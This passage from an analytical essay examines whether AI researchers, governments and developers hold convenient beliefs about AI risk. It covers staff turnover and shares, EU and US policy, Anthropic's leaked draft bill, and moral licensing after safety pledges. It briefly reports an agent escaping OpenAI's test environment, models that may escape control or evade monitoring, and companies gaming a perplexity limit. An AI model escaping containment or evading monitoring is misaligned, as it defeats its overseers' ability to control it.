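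This is rare first-hand testimony that a leading AI researcher was a sincere free-rider, or close to one. But it is the recollection of someone who now campaigns for the other side, and people who change their minds may be too quick to blame their old opinions on bias. In 2015, a good scientist could have concluded from the evidence alone that the danger was remote.

The main argument for staying is that if everyone like Hubinger took the advice, their employers would look like the third row of the table, with an average of 4.4 percent and nobody above 10. Carlsmith made a related argument a year before Bengio's appeal. He argued that somebody has to learn how to make advanced AI safe even if the world also agrees to slow down, because a slowdown is mostly a way to gain time for that work.

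Leaving has effects that the table omits. It deprives a company of skilled people and can strengthen outside scrutiny of the company. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR for the second reason, and titled his essay *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Resignations can also reach the public. Coxon's announcement had 142 million views on X within about two days, and members of Congress from both parties responded by calling for regulation. A junior researcher is unlikely to achieve as much in a meeting. But most resignations attract no attention, and public interest will probably decline as more people resign.

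A public resignation may also change the minds of those who stay. When 100 worried people leave the company in the example, the average estimate falls by 3.8 points. If their warnings raised the estimates of the remaining 900 by about 4.2 points each, the average would return to 12 percent. If they leave quietly, their colleagues may assume they wanted more money or a rest.

### Shares and exit terms

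AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which can affect who stays, who speaks and what people believe. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $5 million and expects a public warning to lower the company's value by 0.1 percent. The warning would cost the engineer $5,000, which is too little to explain much silence. But if resigning in protest meant losing $2 million in shares that the company had promised but not yet handed over, it would cost the engineer 400 times as much.

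Exit terms can add a further financial penalty for speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. After journalists exposed the terms, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anybody's shares. 不懂经 writes that companies may still make leavers choose between their earned shares and their freedom to criticise, and Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the public controversies about Anthropic.

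Shares could lead to sincere free-riding if they changed what employees believe, but not if they only kept employees silent. According to Bénabou and Tirole's theory, a change in belief is most likely while employees can't sell their shares. Carlsmith planned for this possibility. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and to keep talking to people with different views, because people tend to absorb the opinions around them. He had also agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there.

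Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 could affect its staff in opposite ways. They can now watch the price of their shares every day, and Nolan reports that the company's value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion soon afterwards. That gives them a vivid reason to dislike bad news. But once employees can sell their shares, they depend less on the company's future and can afford to resign. The theory would therefore predict more candour, and more departures, among those who have sold.

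### Why the most optimistic company decides

When worried people move from one company to another, the industry's average estimate of the risk stays the same, but the companies' averages move further apart. Suppose two companies each start with the 1,000 staff in the example. If 100 of the most worried people at the first swap places with 100 people at the second who put the risk at 2 percent, the averages go from 12 percent at both companies to 8.2 percent at the first and 15.8 percent at the second. If each company would stop building at an average of 10 percent or more, both would have stopped before the swap, but afterwards the first carries on and exposes everybody to the risk.

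This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. It arises when any one of several actors can do something that affects them all. Each actor estimates how good the action would be, and some estimates will be too high by chance. The actor with the highest estimate goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the group's most optimistic judgement rather than its average one.

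Suppose a new system is too dangerous to build, and each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The table shows the probability that at least one developer builds it, both at that error rate and if convenient beliefs double the rate to 20 percent.

| Number of developers | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
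| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |

Even without self-deception, as in the first column of results, five careful and honest developers would build the system about two times in five. A motivated belief makes things worse, but an outsider who sees only one of five companies go ahead can't conclude that it is fooling itself, because its staff may have made an honest mistake.

The curse is weaker when developers share their evidence, because they then tend to be right or wrong together. It reverses when every member of a group has a veto. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group may reject things that would have benefited it.

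The curse can also strengthen the belief that someone else would build the system anyway. The most optimistic company goes ahead because it thinks the system is safe, and more worried companies follow because they would rather a careful company build it than a careless one. A company that is the only one willing to proceed has reason to doubt its own estimate of the risk, but its executives may prefer to believe that their engineers are better.

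### Selection, persuasion or learning?

Companies could find out how much of a change in opinion comes from turnover. If the number of staff stays the same, then

change in average = *w* × (average change among those who stayed) + (1 − *w*) × (joiners' average − leavers' average)

where *w* is the share of the staff who stayed. In the first example, *w* is 0.9, those who stayed did not change their minds, and joiners are 38 points below leavers, so the change is 0.1 × (−38) = −3.8 points. If instead nobody had left and the average had still fallen by 3.8 points, self-selection could not be the cause.

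Using the formula requires asking the same people the same question more than once. A good study would survey candidates about risk when they apply, including those who later turn down the job or don't get an offer. It would survey them again every six months, when they leave, and a year after that. Outsiders should run it and keep the answers anonymous, since employees may not want their managers to know what they think. No frontier developer appears to have published anything like this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tracks the same employees' output over time, so the company could probably track their beliefs too.

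Persuasion and learning both change the minds of employees who stay, but they should produce different patterns. If employees are learning from the models, those who get access to a new one should change their risk estimates before their colleagues do, and outside evaluators who have the same access but own no shares in the company should move in the same direction. If colleagues or leaders are persuading them, newcomers' estimates should move toward the average of the team they join, even when two teams have seen the same evidence.

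The influence of shares would be harder to isolate, because senior people own more of them and also know more. Comparing people by hiring date could help. Two engineers with the same salary and access who joined a few months apart may hold shares of very different value only because the price rose in between. If, across hundreds of such pairs, the richer engineer became less worried about AI risk than the other, that would be good evidence that the shares had changed their beliefs.

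## Do governments' views of AI risk follow their industries' interests?

Governments could correct for a company's convenient beliefs by imposing safety rules, but they may lose tax revenue, jobs and a military advantage if they restrain their own AI industry. If officials form motivated beliefs, as executives may, governments with large AI industries should tend to think AI is less dangerous than other governments do, and their views should change when their industries do better or worse.

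### A model from environmental treaties

*National Self-interest* (2002), by the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, restates a model they first published in 1994. The model explains a country's support for international environmental rules by its ecological vulnerability (how much damage it would suffer) and its abatement cost (what it would give up to reduce the pollution).

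| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander: little to gain or lose | Pusher: demands strict rules |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it expensive |

The model predicted countries' positions on protecting the ozone layer well. On acid rain it explained only the pushers' positions, since most other countries did little whatever their type. Rowlands applied it to the climate policies of 24 countries in 1995, and 11 behaved as it predicted, compared with about eight expected from guessing at random among the three types he used.

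Costs and benefits can change. When it became cheaper to replace the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, more countries accepted strict rules, and countries that hoped to sell cleaner technology also favoured them. A country's knowledge of its own vulnerability also matters. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. Leaders may also ignore both cost and vulnerability. In a 1997 study, experts said that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the expense or the evidence of harm.

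The model treats vulnerability and cost as separate, so a dragger can admit that a danger exists and still refuse to pay. Sincere free-riding requires the two to be linked, so that a high cost lowers officials' estimate of the danger.

The model is also hard to apply to AI because an extinction-level catastrophe would hurt every country. All of them are therefore highly vulnerable, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their categories become less reliable when countries differ little. If every country is classed as highly vulnerable, a state without frontier developers should be a pusher, while the United States and China should be intermediates. Those two would be draggers only if their officials thought the danger was low.

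### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

During 2023, European Union negotiators made progress on a law with stricter requirements for more powerful general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed those requirements. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that the three governments wanted codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. According to Agence Europe, they also wanted the law to focus on AI systems and their uses instead of the underlying models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a "U-turn" under pressure from domestic AI companies.

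The timing fits the hypothesis. France had a promising developer in Mistral, then less than a year old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Italy fits less well because it had no developer of similar prominence.

BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* reports that the three governments' joint paper also placed the inherent risks in how people apply AI, not in the technology. That view suits companies that make models, because it shifts the legal duties to their customers. It is also reasonable for many everyday harms, since a biased hiring program hurts nobody until an employer uses it. It is much less convincing for a model that might escape its developer's control.

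Less than three weeks earlier, all three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Officials may have changed their minds, but it is just as likely that different ministries handled the two documents, or that the governments thought codes of conduct would be enough.

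Pressure from industry did not settle the matter. The EU still adopted binding rules for general-purpose models, with penalties.

### Who signed in Paris, and who refused

In February 2025, more than 60 governments signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris (Semafor, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). He also said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025).

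Vance's position suited the US, which has the largest AI industry. But China has a large AI industry too, and it signed the Paris summit declaration (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). Australia, which has no frontier developer, also signed it (SiliconANGLE, *Paris AI Summit*, 2025).

Britain gave different reasons from the Americans for rejecting the Paris AI summit declaration. It said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas suggests that Britain wanted to stay close to the United States and already preferred less cautious rules than the EU's.

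A signature on this declaration is weak evidence that a government worries about catastrophe. The text mostly dealt with sustainability, human rights and jobs, and it imposed no burdensome duties. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. France, the host, used the summit to promote investment and present itself as Europe's AI leader. A government could therefore have signed because it was worried, because it wanted investment, or because signing required little of it.

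### The United States changed course twice

American policy is a better test because it has changed several times while the industry kept growing. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that the government persuaded seven companies to make safety promises in July 2023. President Biden then issued an order on sharing safety test results. The United States already had most of the leading developers, so a simple version of the hypothesis would have predicted that the government would play down the risks instead.

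According to the news site NOTUS, technology groups threatened to challenge President Biden's executive order on AI, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The change followed the election of a president with different advisers and supporters, without any sudden increase in the industry's stake.

The second change came in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn bank chiefs about it. In May the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from racing China without guardrails.

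On 21 May Trump refused to sign an order on reviewing new models, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed another version on 2 June (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). It asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but they can decline. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), writes that Trump reportedly rejected the May version after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The consultancy EY says industry had also raised concerns.

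Both of the model's factors seem to have mattered. Mythos made officials feel more vulnerable, much as dying forests had in West Germany, so they wanted to inspect new AI models. The expected cost to industry then made the inspections shorter than first planned. Trump said he objected because of that cost, and he did not say that AI was safe. On this evidence, he seems to be weighing the danger against an advantage more than denying it.

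Companies did not always get what they wanted, either. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was shaken by the plan to vet models. Some people in the industry even missed Biden-style regulation.

By the end of 2026 the US government wanted more safety work but still avoided requiring it. In September it announced an accord with leading companies, which *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. In December the government and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Congress had moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills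 cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The table sets these positions beside each government's industrial stake.

| Government | AI industry | Official position | Did it follow the industry's stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the leading developers | Early alarm in 2023, "opportunity" in 2025, voluntary testing in 2026 | Partly: the stake weakened the rules but did not prevent the turn to testing |
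| France, Germany and Italy | Young developers in France and Germany | Turned against binding rules for models in November 2023 | Yes, though least clearly in Italy |
| European Union | Few frontier developers | Binding rules with penalties | Broadly, since the rules mostly restrain foreign companies |
| Britain | Home of Google DeepMind | Hosted the 2023 summit, refused to sign in Paris, still funds a large testing institute | No clear pattern |
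| China | Several major developers | Signed the declarations of 2023 and 2025 | No, but signing required little |
| Australia | No frontier developer | Signed the same two declarations | Consistent, but signing required little |

### How an industry's interests reach officials

Lobbying can change a policy without changing anybody's beliefs. *Environmental Policy, Public Interest and Political Market*, a comparison of 22 developed countries, concludes that pressure groups explain environmental regulation better than the public interest does. Something similar may have happened in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill with penalties of up to $30 million. The newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* says the final version cut the maximum to $3 million, and a political fund backed by the AI industry ran advertisements attacking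 one of the bill's sponsors. Politicians who fear such advertisements may vote for weaker rules while still privately worried about AI risk.

Officials can also adopt an industry's beliefs sincerely. Governments know much less about frontier models than developers do, so they ask developers for advice. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others had agreed at a White House meeting to the government's framework for reviewing new models, and that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. An official who hears mostly from companies might underestimate the risk without having any motive to do so, in which case any self-deception would have happened inside the companies.

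Some officials come from the industry. In 2025 Sacks, a technology investor, led AI policy at the White House, where he and two colleagues pushed for the speed and light regulation that Silicon Valley preferred, according to Fortune (2025). But reliance on industry can spread alarm too, as when officials learned about Mythos's abilities because Anthropic announced them.

Voters' jobs and savings give politicians a motive to doubt that AI needs regulating, even without lobbying. If a new rule reduces the value of AI companies, pension savers notice within days and can blame the government at the next election, but nobody would see a catastrophe that the rule prevented. A politician would therefore find it comforting to believe that the rule was unnecessary. Voters who fear losing their jobs to AI create pressure in the opposite direction.

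Military rivalry makes restraint look dangerous. A minister who worries about AI may worry more about an enemy getting it first, just as a developer may worry about a careless competitor. Rivalry can also increase concern about particular models. The June order gave the director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, the leading role in deciding which models deserve scrutiny. American officials have worried most about the abilities most useful to a military, such as breaking into computers. The government's main testing centre also appears to have become less independent of politicians. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

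### The bill that Anthropic took to Congress

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

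Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. That bill also requires independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's version much weaker. Under it, evaluators would certify themselves, without a licence or common standards, and the companies they evaluate could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

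Under the draft, the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI such as California's SB 53, and the Commerce Department could never set its own standards for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

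A threshold like this writes into law the belief that evaluators will see a catastrophe coming in time for the government to prove its case. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR doubted that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. If evaluators miss half of all dangerous models, the government has no case against that half, even before judges who are willing to rule in its favor.

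The draft would suit Anthropic's business, and Hashim thinks it reads as though commercial interests had won. But he says it is better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

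Anthropic may also fear the Trump administration more than it fears regulation. It had been fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon contract. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company worries more that officials will use the rules against it than that they will be unable to restrain everyone. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned similarly that under the June order the government could "weaponize" its discretion against companies such as Anthropic. A company with that fear might want judges involved even if it took the danger of AI completely seriously.

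After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The episode shows an AI company trying to write the rules that would govern it, but it is not evidence that any member of Congress came to think AI was safer.

### Why a correlation can't show what officials believe

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule would spare a government an expected loss of 10 units, and that the government supports any rule it thinks will save more than it costs. An honest government estimates the saving correctly, while a self-deceiving one lowers its estimate by half a unit for every unit the rule would cost.

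| Cost of the rule | Honest government | Self-deceiving government |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sees a saving of 10 and supports it | Sees a saving of 8 and supports it |
| 8 | Sees a saving of 10 and supports it | Sees a saving of 6 and opposes it |
| 12 | Sees a saving of 10 and opposes it | Sees a saving of 4 and opposes it |

Both governments oppose the rule when it is expensive enough, so governments with large industries would be more likely to oppose rules even if no official deceived themselves. The two governments take different positions only in the middle row, and an outsider who doesn't know the true saving can't tell which kind of government is objecting.

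Officials' statements about the danger are more informative than their votes, because the honest government admits that 10 is at stake even when it refuses to give up 12. But a bluffing government could believe that 10 is at stake and announce 4, which is exactly what the self-deceiving government would say.

A government's beliefs about AI risk could also shape its industry. A government that sincerely thinks AI is safe will welcome developers and data centres, and so end up with a larger industry. Surveys that compare public concern with AI investment across countries also cannot show which caused the other. People may be calm because AI has made their country richer, or companies may have invested there because people were calm.

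Better evidence would come from a change in an industry's stake that had nothing to do with the danger. For instance, if a country's only frontier developer went bankrupt because of an accounting fraud, and the country's ministers soon began to describe AI as more dangerous, losing the stake would be a plausible cause. The American turn in 2026 doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because Mythos gave officials new evidence of danger just as the industry had more to lose.

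## Do safety pledges make developers feel free to do less?

Governments that hesitate to regulate AI companies have often asked them for safety promises instead. A promise should increase a company's safety effort, since breaking it looks dishonest. But psychologists who study moral licensing think that behaving well can make people more comfortable behaving badly afterwards. If so, a developer that promises to be careful might end up less careful than if it had promised nothing.

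### Credits, credentials and consistency

Psychologists explain licensing in two ways. In the credit version, a good deed earns moral credit. Someone who has just given to charity knows that padding an expense claim is wrong, but feels entitled to do it until the credit runs out. In the credential version, the good deed changes how people interpret what they do later. People who have shown themselves to be honest can see a doubtful claim as a harmless mistake, and can keep doing so because the evidence of their good character doesn't get used up.

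Only the credential version could produce sincere free-riding. A developer spending credit would know it was doing too little, but one with a credential might reason that because it is the careful company, its next launch must be acceptable. This is close to overconfidence in its safeguards, except that the confidence comes from its record of good intentions rather than from any test.

Theories of consistency instead predict that someone who makes a pledge will go on to behave more carefully, because people like their actions to be consistent.

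### Hiring for a cement company

In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) gave Princeton students a chance to show that they weren't prejudiced. In the first of three experiments, some of the 200 students judged five blatantly sexist statements about "most women", others judged milder versions about "some women", and a third group saw no statements. The students then imagined hiring a sales representative for a cement company and rated whether the job suited one sex better, with 4 meaning no difference and 7 meaning much better for men.

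Men who had judged the blatant statements, and mostly rejected them, averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the milder ones and 4.6 for men who had seen none. Women's answers barely differed. Reading the statements without judging them had no effect on another 39 men, so rejecting the statements seems to have mattered more than reading them.

In the second experiment, 132 students picked the best of five job applicants. The outstanding applicant was a white man for some students and a woman or a Black man for others. Students who had seen an outstanding woman or Black man then leaned further toward a white man for a different job, averaging 4.8 compared with 4.4. Choosing an obviously superior candidate is very weak evidence of character, so if the result is right, a pledge that requires almost no sacrifice might still work as a credential.

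The third experiment tested whether the credential works only if the other person knows about it. Some students gave their second answer to a new experimenter, who they thought would never see their first answer. They averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), while students without a credential averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that people were partly reassuring themselves. But this experiment had only 30 participants, divided among three groups.

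### What remains after the failed replications

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken and colleagues, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants. It estimated the effect at *d* = 0.31, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person with a licence behaves worse than about 62 percent of people without one. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign that experiments that found no effect often went unpublished.

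Blanken and others tried to repeat well-known licensing experiments from 2009 in three studies, each large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. They did not find it. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019), Kuper and Bott corrected the pooled estimate of the effect for missing studies. One method reduced it to 0.18 and another to −0.05, which means no licensing. Kuper and Bott suspected the first figure was too high and the second too low.

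Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, proposed that the results conflict because participants were observed in some experiments and not in others. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the effect size was 0.65 when participants knew that someone would see their choices and 0.13 when nobody would. After correction for publication bias, these figures fell to 0.51 and −0.01. Many of the failed replications took place online, where participants sat alone.

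This favours an explanation based on reputation, in which people who have impressed an audience can behave slightly worse without losing its good opinion. It also weakens the connection with sincere free-riding, because people who rely on a good reputation needn't believe anything false about themselves. AI companies make their pledges in public, the setting where the evidence for licensing is strongest. However, that evidence consists of 11 results from 546 people, and the corrected estimate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79.

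Rotella and colleagues also expected licensing to be stronger when the later act was ambiguous, since a credential should help most when the act can be interpreted charitably. They found no such difference. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) pooled 217 results and found that good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured whether people went on to do something bad. By that finding, a pledge would be more likely to encourage a risky release than to reduce a company's spending on safety research.

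### Generous companies and dishonest workers

A company's good deeds might also affect how its employees behave. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people online to transcribe images and paid part of the wage in advance, which made cheating easy. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, workers who read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education work were 20 percent more likely to take the money without finishing or to report readable images as unreadable. When the firm said it was donating on the workers' behalf, there were 30 percent more cheaters than in a control group.

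A gift made in the workers' name had a larger effect, which fits licensing because the gift gave them a share of the good deed. But these workers were alone at their computers, where Rotella and colleagues would expect little or no licensing. In a second experiment, List and Momeni moved part of the wage into the donation. Cheating rose by 25 percent when they moved 5 percent of the wage and by 53 percent when they moved 29 percent. The workers may instead have cheated more because they resented paying for their employer's donation.

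A social mission can also make people work harder. In another experiment that Chicago Booth reports, List and two colleagues hired 170 people to record details from street photographs. Interest in the job was 26 percent higher when people were told that the work would help underprivileged children, and those who took the job after hearing this worked faster and for longer. The mission may have motivated them, or it may have attracted people who were already more diligent. A developer known for safety could benefit in the same way.

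Evidence about whole companies is weaker. For their 2013 paper *License to Ill*, Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied 49 large American companies whose chief executives received regular press coverage. Nealon, writing for the University of California, reports that roughly one harmful act followed every five good ones, and that the pattern was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. Ormiston and Wong attribute this to "moral credits", but they could not assign good deeds to companies at random. A larger company has more opportunities for both kinds of act, and one that expects a scandal has a reason to improve its image first.

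The second possibility has experimental support. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they weren't racist. In such cases the plan to misbehave leads to the good deed, but an outsider who sees a good deed followed by a bad one might call it licensing.

*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* combines company records with experiments on individuals. Companies that exceeded their own targets for social performance tended to do less good or more harm afterwards, while those that fell short tended to improve. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because a more ordinary year usually follows an unusually good one. The experiments are better evidence because they linked the change to how managers saw their company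 and themselves.

### How to recognise licensing in an AI company

A company may weaken a safety pledge for several reasons, and each should leave different traces.

| Explanation | When the pledge should weaken | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | Soon after the company wins credit for good behaviour, even if keeping the pledge is no harder | Unrelated safety work slips too |
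| Rising cost | When the pledge starts to require real sacrifices | Cheap pledges survive |
| Competition | When rivals catch up or decline to make the same pledge | The company offers to do more if rivals join |
| New evidence | After findings about the danger or the safeguard | Outsiders with nothing at stake change their minds too |
| Never meant to bind | No clear moment, since nothing much changes | Vague wording, no checks and no preparations |

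A pledge can become much harder to keep as a company grows, even if the company is no less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Suppose a company promises to delay any model by a month if its safety is in doubt. With annual revenue of $1 billion, a delay puts at most about $83 million at risk. If revenue reaches $60 billion, a delay puts up to $5 billion at risk. A company that was always willing to give up $100 million for safety would keep the promise at first and break it later.

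### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Sixteen companies had signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments by July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

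The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of the low scores have innocent explanations. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and several of the 11 mostly do not develop their own models.

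Low compliance is not evidence of licensing, because the companies might have done even less without the pledge. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can tell from public information whether the pledge changed what the companies did. They also found the wording vague, and the government set up no way to monitor compliance. This is consistent with at least some signatories never intending the pledge to bind them. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, which had emphasized their commitment to safety the most. If the pledge had made companies feel free to do less, we would expect these six to score lower than the rest, but their greater money and expertise could also explain their scores.

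At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Seven of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had signed. One of them, Mistral, got the lowest possible grade for its safety framework, but the signatories as a group did no worse than Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed. With only two non-signatories to compare, we can't conclude much more from the grades.

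### When developers rewrite their own rules

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let itself relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition is the stated trigger, so moral licensing adds little to the explanation. Other revisions strengthen a framework. Later that year, Google DeepMind expanded its own to cover harmful manipulation. Counting only the weakened pledges would make licensing look more common than it is.

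Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its implied commitment to pause is the best candidate for moral licensing, but competition fits the details better. No other developer has been so closely associated with caution, so Anthropic's staff might have felt that the company could be trusted without the promise. However, Anthropic said that it could not act alone, and it still recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which suggests that it was responding to competitors. It probably also mattered that the company had far more revenue to lose from a pause than when it first wrote the policy. New evidence doesn't explain the change well, since models were becoming more dangerous.

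If Anthropic had felt that its past good conduct entitled it to do less, its other safety work should have slipped too. Instead, in the following months it published more about its own failures and promised METR's staff much greater access. That looks more like moral cleansing, in which people try to make up for having fallen short. It is equally possible that Anthropic deliberately swapped a promise it thought it could not keep for more openness.

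### The limits that OpenAI proposed

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on AI and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company could get credit for such a promise long before it had to sacrifice anything. But OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause had damaged its competitive position.

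The measure it suggests for these limits is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th of *N* pieces of text, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*]

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The loss, which is the exponent in the formula for perplexity, carries the same information. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures even though they help competitors see where it stands.

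Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures too, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and get feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

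Kaplan's second objection is that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track models' overall ability after training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These additions would make the limits harder to escape, which counts against any suspicion that a rival is criticizing the rule only because it doesn't want it.

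Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity alone would achieve. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models. If that also holds for the leading companies, a developer could fully comply with the limit and still improve its models about half as fast as it would without one.

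Any company that wants better models will put its effort where the rules still allow it, whether or not its pledge makes it feel virtuous. So pressing ahead elsewhere after limiting pretraining is weak evidence of licensing, though outsiders might think the company is using its good behaviour in pretraining as an excuse. Licensing would be a better explanation if the company also cut safety work unrelated to the limit, such as its security or its testing for biological weapons.

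Moral licensing isn't needed to explain any AI case so far. Competition and rising cost account for the weakened frameworks, while vague wording and a lack of checks account for much of the poor compliance. Licensing may still have made some of these decisions easier, but public records can't show that. A developer could test for it by reminding a random half of its staff about the company's safety pledges, then asking all of them to judge borderline launches. If the reminded half approved more launches, the pledges would be acting as a licence, and if they approved fewer, the pledges would be making them more cautious.

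## Does sincere optimism win better terms in AI negotiations?

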